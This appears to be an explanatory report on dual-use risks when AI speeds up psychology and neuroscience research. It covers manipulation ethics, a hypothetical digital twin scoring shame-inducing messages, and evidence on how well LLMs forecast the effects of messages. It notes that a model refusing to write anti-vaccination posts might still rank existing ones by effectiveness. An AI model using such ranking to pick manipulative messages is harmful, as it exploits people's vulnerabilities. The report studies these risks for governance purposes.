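# Dual-use hazards of AI-accelerated research in psychology and neuroscience

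## What dual use means for the study of the mind

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Psychology and neuroscience produce plenty of dual-use knowledge. A finding about how habits form can help a smoker quit or help a games company keep players at the screen. Artificial intelligence matters here because it speeds up research on how people think and decide, and because some AI systems can be used as models of people. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, can also estimate how a reader will respond to a sentence.

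Much research is dual use, and that alone does not make it dangerous. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, reserves the term "dual-use problem" for cases where someone is deciding whether to create or spread scientific knowledge that has good and bad uses, and the risk of the bad uses is serious enough that it is unclear whether going ahead is permissible. The decision could fall to a scientist planning a study, a government considering whether to fund it, or a journal editor considering whether to publish it. Almost any fact about human decision-making has good and bad uses, so most of the difficulty is in estimating the risk.

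### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A doctor might use persuasion, manipulation or coercion to get a reluctant patient to take a medicine. Persuasion changes beliefs or actions by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject, as when the doctor explains what the drug does, what the side effects are and why the benefit seems worth them. Manipulation works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, as when the doctor exaggerates the danger of going without the drug so that the patient decides out of fear. Coercion takes away a person's acceptable alternatives, as when the doctor threatens to end all treatment unless the patient complies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the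 way that person reaches decisions".

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and even everyday cases are hard to classify. Some define it as hidden influence, but people who are nagged or guilt-tripped usually know what is happening. Others include any influence that does not work by giving reasons. This is too broad, since a graphic warning about smoking may tell smokers nothing new and still seem legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Both statements are true, and some evidence suggests that the first leads more patients to agree to the operation. Philosophers still disagree about whether the surgeon has manipulated anyone.

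Researchers also define persuasion and manipulation differently, which affects how to read their results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour and treats manipulation as a harmful kind of it. Its measure of "persuasive efficacy" records how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed, whatever tactic caused the change. A persuasion figure from such a study may therefore include some effects of manipulation.

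Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and outcome harm is any bad result that follows. If a doctor frightens a patient into taking a medicine and it works, the patient has suffered only process harm. Legal definitions often depend on the outcome. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

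Sometimes the wording of a message doesn't show whether it helps or exploits the recipient. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge serves that person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on customer behaviour. To tell which, an observer would need to know who wanted the nudge sent, and probably also what the recipient believed about the reason for it.

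### The therapist and the platform

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, Diego, whom a clinic is treating for depression and anxiety. The clinic has a digital twin of him, a model built to answer or act as he would. Its data include therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep readings from a wearable device, calls to crisis lines and patterns of phone use. Before changing Diego's treatment, his care team tries the options on the model, for example to see whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate him or deepen his shame.

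Suppose the model scores twenty draft messages by how much shame each would provoke. The therapist discards the messages with the highest scores, but a platform that had noticed Diego spending more when he feels ashamed would send them. Both use the same data and scores, so research that improves the predictions helps both. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that rules for such models should treat dual use as the default condition rather than an exceptional kind of misuse. They add that a very accurate model of someone's vulnerabilities may be more dangerous than a poor one if the model's owner has a reason to exploit them.

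Errors in a model of Diego would also arguably hold back its helpful use more than its harmful one. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that a model might correctly predict that a patient will miss appointments, but blame low motivation when the cause is unreliable transport. A therapist who believed that explanation could do real damage, whereas a platform has less need to understand why a message works.

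The case assumes that a model can rank messages for one individual, that the ranking works better than whatever the platform would have done without it, and that the platform can reach Diego at the right moment. Each assumption belongs to a different stage of a longer process.

### From measurement to influence

Turning knowledge of the mind into influence over people takes five steps:

1. Measure people. The data may be questionnaire answers, experimental results, clicks, purchases or recordings of brain activity.
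2. Predict their responses. A model estimates how a group, or one person, would react to something they have not yet seen.
3. Design a message or an interface around the prediction.
4. Deliver it, which takes an audience and some way of reaching it.
5. Learn from the result, and use it to improve the next round of measurement and prediction.

Progress at one step does not automatically carry over to the others. A laboratory with excellent predictions influences nobody if it has no audience. A platform with a very large audience can influence people effectively even with poor predictions, because it can show two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and keep whichever does better (an A/B test). Research papers mostly report on measurement and prediction, whereas any harm comes after delivery. Anyone who claims that a new model is dangerous therefore has to explain how its measurements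 or predictions would lead to that harm.

### Percentage points, correlation and Cohen's d

Evidence about the different steps comes in different units. The simplest is the percentage-point effect, which is the difference between treated and untreated people on a 0 to 100 scale or in the share who act. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, asked people to rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model, while a control group read information cards. With invented numbers, if the first group's average rises from 50 to 58 and the control group's from 50 to 53, the conversation's effect is 5 points. If 4% of untreated people donate and 5% of treated people do, the effect is 1 percentage point. An advertiser could truthfully call that a 25% increase, so it matters whether a source reports percentage points or relative change.

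Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, which is 9% for a correlation of 0.3 and 64% for 0.8. Correlation doesn't show whether predictions are the right size. If a model predicts that five messages will shift opinion by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, and the true shifts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 point, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is ten times too large. A model can therefore be excellent at picking the most persuasive message in a set even when that message barely changes opinion.

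Cohen's *d* makes effects on different scales comparable by dividing them by the spread between individuals:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the untreated group) / standard deviation

If people's answers on the belief scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point effect gives a *d* of 0.2, which by convention is small (0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). With bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen treated person would then score higher than a randomly chosen untreated person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. The effect on any individual is weak, but the total effect across a large population can still be substantial. In an audience of ten million, changing the share who act by 1 percentage point changes the number who act by 100,000.

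### Judging a claimed misuse

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts claims about malicious uses of AI by whether a system could serve a given harmful purpose at all (plausibility), how well it does so (performance), and whether anyone uses it that way in practice (observed use). Each stage needs different evidence. To assess plausibility, testers usually act as an attacker and try to get the system to do the harmful thing once. Assessing performance takes benchmarks and experiments, along with an estimate of what the system adds to the methods a bad actor already has. Evidence of observed use comes from journalism, incident databases and companies' monitoring of their own services.

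For Diego's platform, plausibility means that a model can pick out shaming messages better than chance. Performance is a harder test, because the model is compared with a competent copywriter or the platform's own A/B tests. Evidence of observed use would be something like internal documents showing that a company had used a model this way.

A negative answer is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Goldstein and Sastry note, testers who fail to get a dangerous result may not have found the right prompt or tool, and people who misuse a system try to hide it. The framework also doesn't fully fit the present subject. It is about bad actors, but a firm that exploits its customers' weaknesses may be well within the law and think of the work as marketing.

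### How the concern reached neuroscience

The classic examples of the dual-use problem come from nuclear physics. Several participants in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, doubted whether they should take part. Its scientific head, Robert Oppenheimer, later said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded. Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism, the idea that scientists may make decisions about research without considering the morality of its likely uses. He rejects its strong form by comparing scientists to a manufacturer of cleaning chemicals that can also be used to make illicit drugs. Most people think the manufacturer should consider who is buying the chemicals, and scientific knowledge is also a tool.

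The term "dual use" originally marked the line between civilian and military technology. *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* (Ulnicane, 2020) reports that Cold War governments saw dual use as a nuisance for export control, while later governments promoted it as a way to get more from research budgets. The moral sense, which contrasts benign with malign uses, took hold after 2001. Debate that year centred on Australian researchers who had inadvertently created an extremely lethal mousepox virus, according to a reply in *Limits of Dual Use* in Issues in Science and Technology. The debate intensified after two later studies produced variants of the H5N1 influenza virus that could spread through the air between ferrets.

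Neuroscience entered the debate largely through national security. Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, report that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, received about $240 million for cognitive neuroscience in the 2011 fiscal year. The military's interests included brain–computer interfaces, drugs against fatigue and lie detection. Companies were already selling lie detection by brain scan, although many scientists disputed that it worked. Another worry was oxytocin, a hormone that several studies had linked to trust. A 2008 report by the US National Research Council listed it as a "neuropeptide of interest", and some writers suggested that it could be used for covert manipulation. Tennison and Moreno judged that its use as a truth serum was far from confirmed. Both ideas were plausible enough to attract attention and money well before anyone had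 shown that they worked, which is a reason for caution about newer claims.

The Human Brain Project made the most deliberate attempt to deal with dual use. This ten-year European programme began in 2013 with about €400 million of EU funding, and the EU required its research to focus exclusively on civil applications. In *The Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), Tara Mahfoud and three co-authors argued that this rule was inadequate, since benign intentions do not stop others from using the results and the border between civil and military had blurred. They proposed looking for harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military. Their political category covers authorities that use neuroscience to change attitudes, emotions or behaviour. Within it, an anti-smoking campaign would raise far fewer objections than an effort to turn citizens against a minority.

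The project's ethics group adopted the same four domains in its opinion on "responsible dual use", published on 21 December 2018. The opinion drew on several years of work, including a Danish Board of Technology consultation of 2,289 citizens in 12 countries. According to Ulnicane, who helped prepare it, the opinion recommended that the project assess its research for uses of concern, ensure responsible use of its data and services, set conditions for working with institutions that take military money, and teach its scientists about dual use. It also recommended that the EU look beyond researchers' stated aims and set up an advisory body. The project's leadership approved the opinion and created a working group to carry it out, but Research Professional News reported that open science makes it hard to manage what others do with brain research.

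The four domains do not include commerce, so they would not cover a company that used brain research to choose messages for its own customers, such as the platform in Diego's case.

### How this differs from pathogens

Policies on dual-use research were developed around germs, and they fit the study of the mind badly. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* (Gronvall, 2017) quotes the official American definition, which covers life-science research that someone could "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A study of which messages make people ashamed would rarely meet this definition.

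One reason is that the harm is diffuse. Doctors can count the patients in an outbreak, but manipulation may cost each person only a little money, or shift an opinion slightly, without anyone noticing the harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a gradual loss of public trust in information among the possible effects of AI manipulation. Such harms are hard to trace to a particular message, let alone to the research behind it.

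The knowledge is also widespread already. Gronvall says much the same about biological weapons, since the knowledge and materials are accessible around the world and medicine needs the same skills. But biology has some physical checkpoints, whereas a manipulative message requires no materials that a supplier could refuse to sell. For example, a person who wants to build a virus from scratch may have to order genetic material, and many of the companies that make it screen their orders.

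The largest difference is legal. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire category of weapons, and no country openly runs an offensive programme. Nobody could sensibly ban influencing people, which includes advertising, fundraising and public health campaigns. The Issues in Science and Technology reply cites the philosopher Neil Levy's remark that manipulation is manipulation whether or not it is "neuro", and argues that without strong institutions to regulate propaganda, it hardly matters whether the methods are new. If that is right, the danger of a new model or finding depends on how much it adds to what advertisers and platforms can already do legally, and the people best placed to misuse it would not need to break the law or hide.

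## How much AI speeds up psychology and neuroscience

AI could speed up research on the mind and so add to what advertisers and platforms can already do. How much faster the research gets depends on which parts of a study AI can take over. In a typical behavioural study, researchers read earlier work, form a hypothesis, design an experiment, recruit participants, collect and analyse the data, and write a paper. AI now helps at every stage, but it helps much more with desk work than with the time spent with participants.

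### The stages of a study

Reading is one of the most common uses of AI in research. In the publisher Elsevier's survey, *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, 61% of respondents use AI to find and summarise new studies, while 38% use it to analyse data. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, reports that Robin, an AI system for biomedical research, went through hundreds of papers in about 30 minutes, which its developers estimated would take a person 294 hours.

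AI also suggests hypotheses. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were still looking for a direction often asked the model what to investigate. Those with a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or assess it.

At the design stage, AI can calculate how many participants a study needs, draft the plan and program the experiment. Researchers can also test their questions on LLM-simulated participants before paying real ones.

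Recruitment for online studies is easy to automate because software can send instructions to platforms such as Prolific, where people take part in research for pay. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an online trial with 1,193 participants in which AI managed the recruitment, random assignment, delivery and data collection. The trial replicated eight classic hypotheses. But AI doesn't make participants answer faster, and each volunteer in a brain-imaging study still has to lie in a scanner.

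AI probably speeds up neuroscience most at the analysis stage, because researchers can record from thousands of neurons at once but many labs lack the skills to analyse the results. Ben Dichter, who runs a neuroscience software consultancy, writes in *Should neuroscientists 'vibe code'?* (The Transmitter) that he has watched researchers spend months learning analyses that an AI agent could now generate in hours. His team connected agents to public archives of brain recordings. The agents reproduced well-known findings, such as cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle, about as well as a competent first-year graduate student. Dichter was unsure whether they could discover anything new.

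### Studies that AI ran mostly by itself

The Australian company Explore Science built a system of more than 50 AI agents that takes a study from idea to finished manuscript. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, describe three studies of visual memory and mental imagery that it produced from one online experiment with 288 participants. One study asked whether people with vivid mental imagery are more influenced by what they have just seen, and found that they are not. The AI's share of the work took about 17 hours per study:

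| Stage | Average AI time | Average AI cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and forming a hypothesis | 1 h 59 min | $6.69 |
| Designing the experiment | 17 min | $1.91 |
| Setting up recruitment | 30 s | $0.08 |
| Analysing the data | 8 h 32 min | $52.61 |
| Deciding whether to run more experiments | 6 min | $0.66 |
| Making figures and tables | 3 h 46 min | $29.16 |
| Writing, reviewing and formatting | 2 h 14 min | $23.02 |
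| Total | 16 h 55 min | $114.12 |

People still did a lot of the work. They supplied the pre-programmed memory and imagery tasks and obtained ethics approval. They checked the recruitment settings and launched the experiment by hand, although the system could have launched it with a single command. Two experimenters watched for messages from participants, and people chose between versions of some figures.

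Expert reviewers praised the manuscripts' clear writing and careful data checks, but they also found misrepresented theories, contradictions and claims that the data did not support. One study had usable data from only 277 participants, although the system had calculated that it needed 566. When the company reran that study five times, the analyses differed considerably but all reached the same broad conclusion. The system used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

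A Stanford system, AUTO-PSYCH, also launches its own experiments and uses the results to design the next ones. In *auto-psych*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested it on the classic question of why people think some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. Participants see two sequences and pick the more random one. Each theory is a short program that predicts how likely people are to choose each sequence.

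To design an experiment, an agent drafts 100 to 300 pairs of sequences and scores each pair *c* by its expected information gain:

EIG(*c*) = H(M) − Σ P(*r* | *c*) × H(M | *r*, *c*)

Here H(M) measures the uncertainty about which theory is right, and the sum runs over the possible answers *r*. The gain is zero when two theories predict the same answer to a pair, and high when they assign high probability to opposite answers, because one response then nearly identifies the right theory. The system picks pairs with high gain, recruits 40 people and fits the theories to their answers. One agent then looks for patterns that the best theory fails to predict, and another proposes new theories to explain them.

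The Stanford team ran this process three times, with three experiments in each run. Collecting the data for each experiment took 25 to 48 minutes. The best new theory accounted for 66% of the variation in people's average choices, compared with 56% for the best of the four theories the team had supplied. Noise in the data limits any theory to about 80%. Human researchers had chosen the problem, written a strict template for the experiments and obtained ethics approval. The new theories were also mostly cautious revisions of the old ones, and coin flips are an unusually simple subject.

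### Time saved and papers finished

The broadest evidence on time savings is a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI saves these scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, that would mean doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast. But many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so AI seems to be producing ideas faster than scientists can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

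Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised trial of social scientists. The company recruited researchers who didn't yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to its agent Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so more may still follow. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own did produce more research than non-adopters, but part of that difference probably reflects who chooses to adopt them, which is a reason to trust the trial more.

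None of these figures is specific to psychology or neuroscience. Psychologists probably took part in the trial, because they were a sizeable group in an earlier Anthropic survey that recruited researchers by offering Claude accounts. However, the headline results don't separate them from other participants. Liao and colleagues compare seven fields, none of them psychology or neuroscience. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much AI has sped up either field as a whole.

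Estimates for some other fields are larger. In Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Hermle, Jones and colleagues combine an analysis of 207,000 research sessions with an economic model. They estimate that current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and that output could rise 15 or 16 times if AI did every non-physical stage of research. They present these as scenarios rather than forecasts. Researchers in both fields have to wait for human participants less often than psychologists do.

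### Why participants set the pace

A simple formula explains how large savings on single tasks can add up to a small gain overall. Suppose that AI makes a share *p* of a study's time run *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If the steps that take up half of a study's time run ten times faster, the whole study runs 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times faster. If those steps took no time, the study would run only twice as fast. Data analysis takes up an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Making analysis ten times faster would therefore speed up research by a factor of about 1.33, and making it instant by 1.38. A tenfold speedup overall would require AI to speed up at least 90% of the work.

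In psychology, much of the time that AI cannot shorten is spent running studies with participants. A trial of a twelve-week therapy takes at least twelve weeks, however quickly an agent analyses the results. A short online task takes far less time, as the Stanford experiments show. Testing which of several messages changes people's answers is much more like the coin-flip task than the therapy trial, so AI may speed up research on persuasion more than research on treatment.

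The formula covers one study at a time. A laboratory could run many at once, but it would have to pay for more participants. In Explore Science's experiment, the participants cost about $4,500, roughly 40 times as much as the AI's work on one study. Avoiding this cost is much of the appeal of models that could stand in for participants or their brains, if they turn out to be accurate enough. A large platform needs such models less, because it can already experiment on its users without paying them.

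### Replication and nudges

Faster research helps a therapist or a manipulator only if its findings are true, and many findings in psychology have not held up. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large on average.

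*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) attributes this replication crisis largely to flexible choices about data and analysis that researchers often don't disclose. If a treatment has no effect and a researcher tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent could run all 20 in an afternoon. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents could produce many plausible results this way unless researchers also run new experiments designed to disprove them. Dichter adds that a small change in the wording of a request may lead an agent to use a different statistical method. But AI also makes studies easier to repeat, so it could make research either more or less reliable overall.

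Research on nudges shows how far published effects can exceed real ones. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as adding a reminder or changing the default, without removing any options. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. At that size, a randomly chosen person who was nudged would score higher than a randomly chosen person who wasn't about 62% of the time.

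Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which raises the average effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) corrected the same data for this and got *d* = 0.04, close to nothing (51% instead of 62%). The results still varied a lot between studies, so some nudges may work even if the average one barely does.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, got around the problem by obtaining the full record of trials from two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and mostly tested changes to letters, emails and similar messages. The nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of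 the gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse.

On these figures, someone planning a manipulation campaign from journal articles would expect about six times the effect they were likely to get. The true effect could still be useful to them if the audience were large. An organisation that runs its own large trials would learn the realistic figure quickly, because it sees the failures as well as the successes.

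### Prediction without explanation

Some psychologists think using AI this way is a mistake from the start. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest set out the objection in a 2026 paper, which they discuss in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. They argue that AI systems are not minds and can never reach human-level cognition, so a system that seems to think like a person is only a "decoy". They also argue that a model can predict what someone will do without explaining it, just as people made accurate tide tables long before they understood what causes the tides. Van Rooij and Guest expect that if psychologists hand theorising over to AI, the field will get stuck in existing theories and future scientists will lose their skills.

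Galit Yovel, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, makes the opposite case, though not as a direct reply. *How AI can advance psychological science* (Yovel, 2025) argues that AI models allow experiments that nobody could do on people, because researchers can control everything a model is trained on but not everything a person has ever seen. For example, neural networks trained to recognise faces show several quirks of human face perception, while networks trained on other objects do not. This supports the idea that the brain has specialised machinery for faces. Critics object that such work replaces one black box with another. Yovel answers that psychologists have a century of experience studying black boxes, and that they can remove parts of a network or change its training to see what happens.

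The Stanford results give some support to van Rooij and Guest. The three runs ended with theories that made similar predictions but explained the mind differently. Two of the theories were based on comparison with a mental picture of a random sequence, and the third on a form of statistical reasoning. There is also some evidence of narrowing in other sciences. Physics World reports that an analysis of 41.3 million papers in six fields, not including psychology, found that AI raises scientists' productivity but shrinks the range of topics they study collectively.

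Even if van Rooij and Guest are right, the problem they raise would do little to limit misuse, because a platform like the one in Diego's case has little need to know why a message works. Explanation matters more when conditions change, because predictions that hold in one setting may fail in another. A manipulator with only predictions would have to keep testing messages as conditions changed.

### The claim of tenfold growth

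Some posts on AI-risk forums claim that the capability for psychological research and manipulation grows tenfold every four years, or about 78% a year. In *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, trevor (2023) argues that such research and manipulation are already widespread and depend on behavioural data from huge numbers of unsuspecting users.

The claim is hard to test without knowing what is supposed to be growing. If it is the effect on people's behaviour, the growth can't last. Starting from the nudge units' 1.4 percentage points, the effect would reach 14 points after four years and 140 after eight, but the maximum is 100. Well-known persuasion tactics are also fairly weak. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a more sceptical forum post, cites an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.17 between compliance and the "foot in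 the door" tactic, in which someone asks for a small favour before a larger one. That is 2 to 3% of the variation in compliance.

Fast growth is more plausible in the number of experiments someone can run. Explore Science's agents did in 17 hours what can take researchers weeks or months. But the social scientists who received a coding agent started 14% more projects, far less than a tenfold increase.

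The academic evidence can't rule out faster progress inside companies. Platforms have far more data than universities, don't have to wait for participants and publish little of what they learn. But these advantages don't support the figure of ten, and platforms could run huge experiments long before LLMs.

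## Models that predict how groups respond to messages

Organisations that cannot experiment on their own users, as a large platform can, have to guess which message will work or pay people to read drafts. A cheaper option is to simulate the experiment, using an LLM in place of people. Researchers also call this "silicon sampling".

### Running an experiment on a model

Suppose a health agency has written a letter encouraging people to get a flu vaccine. To forecast its effect with an LLM, a researcher would:

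1. Describe the treatment. The prompt contains the letter and the question that real participants would answer after reading it, such as how likely they are to get vaccinated, from 0 to 100.
2. Sample simulated respondents. Each has a short profile, giving for example their age, sex, education and political party, and the mix of profiles matches the population.
3. Collect answers. The LLM estimates how people with these profiles would answer with the letter and without it.
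4. Average the answers in each condition and compare them.

If the averages are 61 with the letter and 56 without it, the forecast effect is 5 points. The same simulated person can take part in both conditions if each is run in a separate session, as in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), whereas a real participant who had read the letter could not then respond as if they hadn't.

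Researchers can also train a model specifically to predict how people respond. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) made simulated answers more accurate by training LLMs on data from 210 past experiments.

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) writes in *Frontiers in Making up People* that he is still confused about why anyone thinks the idea is a good one. He says a poll that claims to measure what people think today has to involve those people, but he accepts that a forecast of something countable, such as votes, can come from any model that predicts well. Someone who wants to know which message will work needs only a forecast.

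### The Nature study

The best-known test of the method appeared in Nature in 2026. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and had GPT-4 simulate them. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments and used nationally representative samples, so their results should be fairly free of the selective reporting that inflates much of the published literature.

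GPT-4's forecasts followed the real effects closely. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. Using the data released with the Nature version, Shao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons that the original researchers had made predictions about.

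The correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, which suggests that they did not depend on the results being in its training data. Leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also did well.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study for The Conversation, notes that combining the two worked better than either alone. He says the main weakness is that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its accuracy was good across demographic groups overall, though somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

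Correlations were lower on a second set of experiments, 15 megastudies with 606 effects, although they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A megastudy is a very large experiment that compares many interventions with the same goal, such as different messages to encourage vaccination. The correlations were probably lower because megastudies are a harder test. Across 70 unrelated experiments, some treatments obviously matter more than others, and predicting those differences raises a model's correlation. In a megastudy, every intervention is a serious attempt at the same goal. Choosing between drafts of a message is the same kind of problem, so the headline correlation of 0.85 overstates how well a model would predict which draft works best.

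The researchers also tested a harmful use: whether GPT-4 could identify which social media posts were likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages and still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set. He argues that safeguards may therefore have to cover ranking, optimising and targeting as well as obviously harmful requests. That would be difficult without blocking legitimate work, because a health agency would need the same ranking to decide which false posts to rebut first.

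### Forecasting economics experiments

The economist Eva Vivalt tested much newer models than GPT-4 in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), first posted in October. She gave each model the plan that economists had registered before running a study and asked directly for the size of the effect and a range of likely values, rather than simulating respondents. The models had no web access.

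The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all on randomised trials. The papers' results first became public in 2026, and Vivalt tested each model only on papers that came out after its training cutoff. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was therefore tested on only 862 questions from 21 papers released since May.

Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, on the same scale as Cohen's *d*. Using the average effect from the other papers as every forecast would have given a median error of 0.082. Vivalt's main measure is the mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Astra scored 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the average of the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero. GPT-5.1 scored 0.030 on the same questions, so forecasts seem to improve as models do.

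The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. About 80% of the real effects fell within the models' 80% prediction intervals, which tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict. Longer study plans led to more accurate forecasts.

The sample has some limits. Vivalt dropped about half of the initial 3,068 effects, mostly because the plan and the finished paper did not match closely enough. The studies also cover many kinds of economic intervention, including a few unusual ones such as school phone bans. It is easier to predict that one policy will do more than a very different one than to rank ten versions of the same appeal.

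### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) observe in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have had little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real ones. Researchers often check whether the simulated answers look realistic, for example whether they have the right averages and differences between groups. But answers can look realistic even when the effect estimated from them is wrong.

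Suppose real people average 60 without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 60 and 66 looks realistic because both averages are within 4 points of the real ones, but it triples the message's effect. A simulation that gives 80 and 82 is 20 points too high on both averages, yet it gets the effect exactly right.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this happens in practice. They had three LLMs simulate each participant in an experiment where 59,508 people in 62 countries had seen one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. They compared the LLMs with ordinary regression models that had access to real participants' answers. The LLMs' errors on individual answers were only 7% larger than the regressions', but their errors on the treatment effects were about twice as large, roughly 9 points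 compared with 4.

Trying to make the answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers, which gave the LLM examples from similar real people, increased the error in 8 of 9 cases, sometimes by a lot. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on climate-friendly action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A researcher with no real experiment to check against would have picked this prompt.

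LLMs predicted behaviour less well than opinion. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but the predicted effects on action followed no clear pattern. One reason may be that LLMs overestimate how consistently people act on their beliefs. Belief in climate change and climate-friendly action correlated at only 0.11 among the real participants but at 0.39 or more in the simulations. This seriously limits the models' usefulness to anyone trying to get people to act, for example to buy, vote or stay at home.

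However, the three LLMs were small and fairly old (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Newer models may do better, but the evidence for that should be measured effects rather than realistic answers.

### Exaggeration and false positives

Simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal, as Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report. A campaign that used them to choose a message for each group could easily be misled.

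A similar problem arises with effects that depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message works on young people but puts older people off.

Shao and colleagues also cite the same work as reporting that GPT-4 often produced a statistically significant effect where the original study had found none. One reason is that researchers can easily simulate a very large number of respondents. A significance test compares a difference with the random noise around it, and the noise shrinks as the number of respondents grows. With enough simulated respondents, even a meaningless half-point difference caused by a quirk in how the LLM processes a prompt will be statistically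 significant.

Shao and colleagues caution that a forecast of zero can count as a successful prediction, because most real effects in this field are small. They counted a forecast as a match if it was statistically equivalent to the real effect within 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 comparisons in the Nature data, but a forecaster who always predicted zero would also have matched 42 of those 58. The other 16 matches required GPT-4 to have responded to the treatment. A simulation that ignored the treatment would have produced between one and two such matches by chance, so GPT-4 did predict some real effects.

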